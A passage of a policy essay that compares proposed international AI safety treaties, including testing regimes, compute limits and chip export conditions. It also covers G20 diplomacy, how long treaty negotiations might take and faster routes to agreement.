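| **Part played by tests** | Decide whether development may continue | Track what smaller models can do | Inform decisions on release; supply common standards |
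| **Members** | Must include the United States and China | The United States and China first, then as many others as possible | The United States and its allies, probably without China |
| **Enforcement** | Each state pauses its own developers | Sanctions, then sabotage or force as a last resort | No advanced chips for countries that don't comply |

Under the Conditional AI Safety Treaty, the developer of a model above the threshold would have to let public testers examine the model at intervals during training. The testers would have deep access to the model, in some cases including its weights. Accredited private auditors would check the company's security and its procedures for managing risk. If the safety institutes found the risk unacceptable, the developer's government would have to make the developer stop.

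Tests can't show that a model is safe, and the UK's own institute said in 2024 that evaluations could not serve as certification. Scholefield and colleagues accept this and reply that the institutes should consider other evidence too, such as a safety case, a structured argument that the risk stays below a set level. Regulators of other dangerous industries already ask for these. The burden of proof would then be on the developer rather than the testers. That rule is sensible for a nuclear plant, because its engineers understand how it can fail. Frontier models are less well understood, so strict testers might never be convinced, and lenient ones might accept a well-written document. The treaty would work only if American and Chinese testers were about equally strict.

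MIRI's draft avoids this problem by hardly relying on tests. It would ban training above 10²⁴ FLOP, about a third of what the Chinese company DeepSeek used for its V3 model in 2024. Training between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Tests of these smaller models would help the technical body decide whether to move the limits. Scher and colleagues would prefer to base limits on what a model can do, but they argue that nobody can reliably predict this before training. They think waiting until a test reveals a danger would be too late, because governments would then have to control the model's use as well as its training, which would take much more intrusive checks.

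This plan would require far more than the others. The United States and China would have to stop building more capable general models, possibly for decades, and ban some AI research, when neither has yet promised the other even one test. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will is missing, but argue that leaders who took even a 10% chance of human extinction seriously would accept these limits. They also argue that governments could start with transparency and confidence-building and add restrictions later. The early stages are plausible, but the later ones depend on persuading both governments that the danger is that great, and many experts are not persuaded either.

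Belfield's plan would start with domestic rules. Regulators would eventually use independent tests to decide whether a high-risk model could be released. As safety institutes compared methods, they would develop common standards, and the new agency would check that countries followed them. Unlike the certification body that Trager and colleagues proposed, it would monitor companies and data centres directly. Countries that failed its checks could not import large numbers of advanced chips. The plan needs few founders because a handful of allies (the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea) dominate the supply chain for those chips.

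China would see this as another attempt to hold it back. Belfield replies that export controls already deny China the best chips, and that the agreement would at least offer them if China met the standards. That is a fair reply, but Washington would have to honour the offer, and Washington's latest chip rule moves in the other direction. Belfield also assumes that Chinese companies can't keep up without a steady supply of new American chips. Moonshot's Kimi K3 came close enough to the frontier to cast some doubt on that.

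### What governments are discussing instead

Current diplomacy is far from any of these designs. On 2 September 2026, technology ministers of the G20, a group of major economies that includes the United States and China, met in Chapel Hill, North Carolina. They issued a joint statement urging each country to write its own rules and to "preserve national sovereignty" over emerging technologies, though they left room for international discussions. The US Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, said all 20 countries had agreed to the statement, according to IANS (2026).

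The ministers also adopted the G20's *Carolina Principles for Emerging Technologies* (2026). These favour existing rules for each sector, with new regulation only where the old rules leave a gap, and describe international cooperation as voluntary. Under the principles, governments should also consider what people lose when rules delay a technology. Neither text is binding, and neither rules out common tests. The statement encourages members to advance the science of measuring AI. But it would be hard to get from these texts to a treaty under which foreign testers could stop a release.

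Britain wants the same group to go further. Prime Minister Andy Burnham hopes to agree a Manchester Compact on AI during Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four elements:

- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it goes wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents.
- Independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks.
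- The public can be confident that AI is a force for good and that bad actors can't get hold of it.

Independent checks are the part of the announcement closest to a testing regime. The announcement doesn't specify who the experts would be, which models they would see or what would follow from a bad result. AISI is due to publish details of new international standards before the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, and these may answer some of those questions. AISI said that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work for more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

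Burnham presents Britain as an "honest broker" with good relations in Washington, Brussels and Beijing, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*. Britain can also offer AISI's expertise, which Burnham has opened to other countries. But *How the UK should push for safer AI* (Krasodomski, 2026) points out that Britain needs the support of the United States and China. Both could probably accept a sentence about human control, because Xi has called for it and the two countries' leaders have reportedly applied it to military decisions. Independent checks will be harder to agree on, because Trump has called warnings of an existential threat a hoax and the G20 works by consensus, so one government can weaken the whole text. The most likely result is a statement of principles with voluntary standards attached, which could still be useful, especially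 if China agreed to try the standards.

The United Nations has two new AI bodies. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI assesses evidence, and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance brings governments together. Neither can inspect a laboratory or set a binding limit. Chan and Alden, of the London School of Economics, mention the panel when they warn of a "hollowness risk" in global AI governance. The panel could still help a later treaty, because countries that disagree about whether a danger exists will not agree on a limit. Agreement on the science came before progress on climate change and biodiversity, according to research that Scholefield and colleagues cite.

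In *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) think better summits can't overcome the obstacles. They call enforceable agreements "politically untenable for both countries at present". The United States has no incentive to bind its industry by treaty when it could regulate at home, and it prefers to shield the industry from regulation altogether. China can't accept checks that give outsiders access to confidential weights and training methods.

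Events since the paper came out in March mostly support its argument. The United States and China have agreed to talk about AI and report incidents to each other, but neither promise is enforceable. China's objection may be easier to overcome than the paper suggests, because a sealed test site would let testers run a model without taking its weights, if the hardware proved secure. The American objection won't be removed by technical means because it is political.

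### How long would a treaty take?

Some arms-control agreements took less than two years from the first talks to entry into force, and others took more than a decade.

| Agreement | Talks began | Signed | In force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | 1965 | 1968 | 1970 |
| SALT I, on missile launchers | 1969 | 1972 | 1972 |
| START I, on long-range nuclear weapons | 1982 | 1991 | 1994 |
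| New START, its successor | 2009 | 2010 | 2011 |

Verification explains much of the difference in how long these treaties took to negotiate. SALT I was fairly quick because each side could count the other's launchers with its own satellites. Belfield notes that Soviet objections to on-site inspections had held up earlier agreements. START I included such inspections and took more than 12 years. New START's negotiators could reuse much of what START I had set up. An AI treaty would need inspections from the start, because satellites can show a data centre but not what a model can do, and its negotiators would have no earlier treaty to copy.

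The work would continue after the treaty took effect. The IAEA started in 1957 with safeguards only for research reactors and small power reactors. Its members did not agree on a standard model for inspections until the early 1970s.

If talks on an AI treaty began in January 2027, the treaty would enter into force in autumn 2028 at the pace of New START, in late 2029 at the pace of SALT I, and in 2039 at the pace of START I.

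Whether any of these dates is early enough depends on how soon AI can automate AI research. In 2025 Scher and colleagues cited independent experts whose median dates for this ranged from 2028 to 2033. But the AI Futures Project wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026) that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would likely arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down. Burnham said in November that self-improving AI "has come a lot closer in recent months" (CNA, *UK's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, 2026). If the 2027 forecast is right, even a treaty as quick as New START would arrive too late to govern that step.

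Other forecasters expect a much slower pace. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) asked about a broader milestone, AI that outperforms 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming it comes this century, the median expert put it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. If they are right, even a treaty that took as long as START I would come in time. But the survey ran in April and May, before much of this year's progress.

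A treaty would come too late for some dangers, because models that can attack a weakly defended network are already public. It could still apply to stronger models, but delay would make any fixed limit less useful. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to train a model of a given ability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, three years of talks would cut the requirement to about one twenty-seventh, so a limit of 10²⁶ FLOP in the first draft would have to fall to about 4 × 10²⁴ to catch equally capable models. Negotiators would do better to agree on how to set the limit than to spend those years negotiating a fixed number.

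### Faster routes

One way to save time is to agree on the outline first. A framework convention sets out general aims and institutions, and members add detailed rules later in separate agreements called protocols. The results vary. Countries signed a framework convention on the ozone layer in 1985 and the Montreal Protocol two years later. The climate convention of 1992 led to the Kyoto Protocol in 1997, but that took effect only in 2005, without the United States. Scholefield and colleagues cite two legal scholars, Matthijs Maas and José Jaime Villalobos, who advise that an AI convention should list its protocols in advance, with a timetable for negotiating them. The first protocol could cover common tests. Without a deadline, governments could use the framework as an excuse to postpone the difficult negotiations.

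States can also apply a treaty provisionally, before they have all ratified it. Governments applied the GATT, the world's main trade agreement, this way from 1948 until the World Trade Organization replaced it in 1995. Under an AI treaty, the two sides could start exchanging test results on the day they signed. But provisional application doesn't give a government powers it lacks under its own country's law. An American president could share CAISI's results at once, but would probably need Congress to pass a law before foreign inspectors could enter a company's laboratory.

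A US president can avoid a further delay by making an executive agreement, which doesn't need the two-thirds Senate vote that a treaty does. But the next president can drop it just as easily, so this route suits a first agreement on shared tests better than a lasting limit on development.

The quickest useful agreement would probably start with only the United States and China, which have most of the leading AI developers. The 1963 treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water started with three countries, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain. The final talks took less than two weeks, though they followed five years of discussions, and the treaty came into force about two months after the three signed it. More than 100 other countries soon signed too. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States alone halted, a Chinese company might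 catch up in about six months. If China halted too, the next country would probably need a couple of years, which would give the two powers time to bring others in.

Smaller countries might resent rules they had no part in writing, as many resent the NPT's division between states that may have nuclear weapons and states that may not. They would have more reason to join if members shared testing expertise and access to computing power.

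Wilkinson and colleagues expect rapid progress only after a crisis, so they want governments to prepare "off-the-shelf" treaty texts now, with agreed red lines and a formal role for safety institutes in an emergency. A treaty has followed a crisis quickly before. The Chernobyl nuclear reactor exploded in April 1986, and a convention was in force by the end of October, but it only required countries to report such accidents. Inspection rights would be much harder to agree in a few months.

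A crisis could also make agreement harder. If an AI system damaged an American power grid and officials suspected China, Washington might respond with sanctions before anyone established the cause. The incidents of 2026 have not produced a treaty. When an attack that AI tools probably enabled hit Britain's welfare ministry in November, Burnham responded with an investigation, a review of cyber defences and a call for international principles. A draft treaty that American and Chinese experts had already discussed, with tests they had tried on a public model, would give the two governments something to sign if a worse incident changed their minds.
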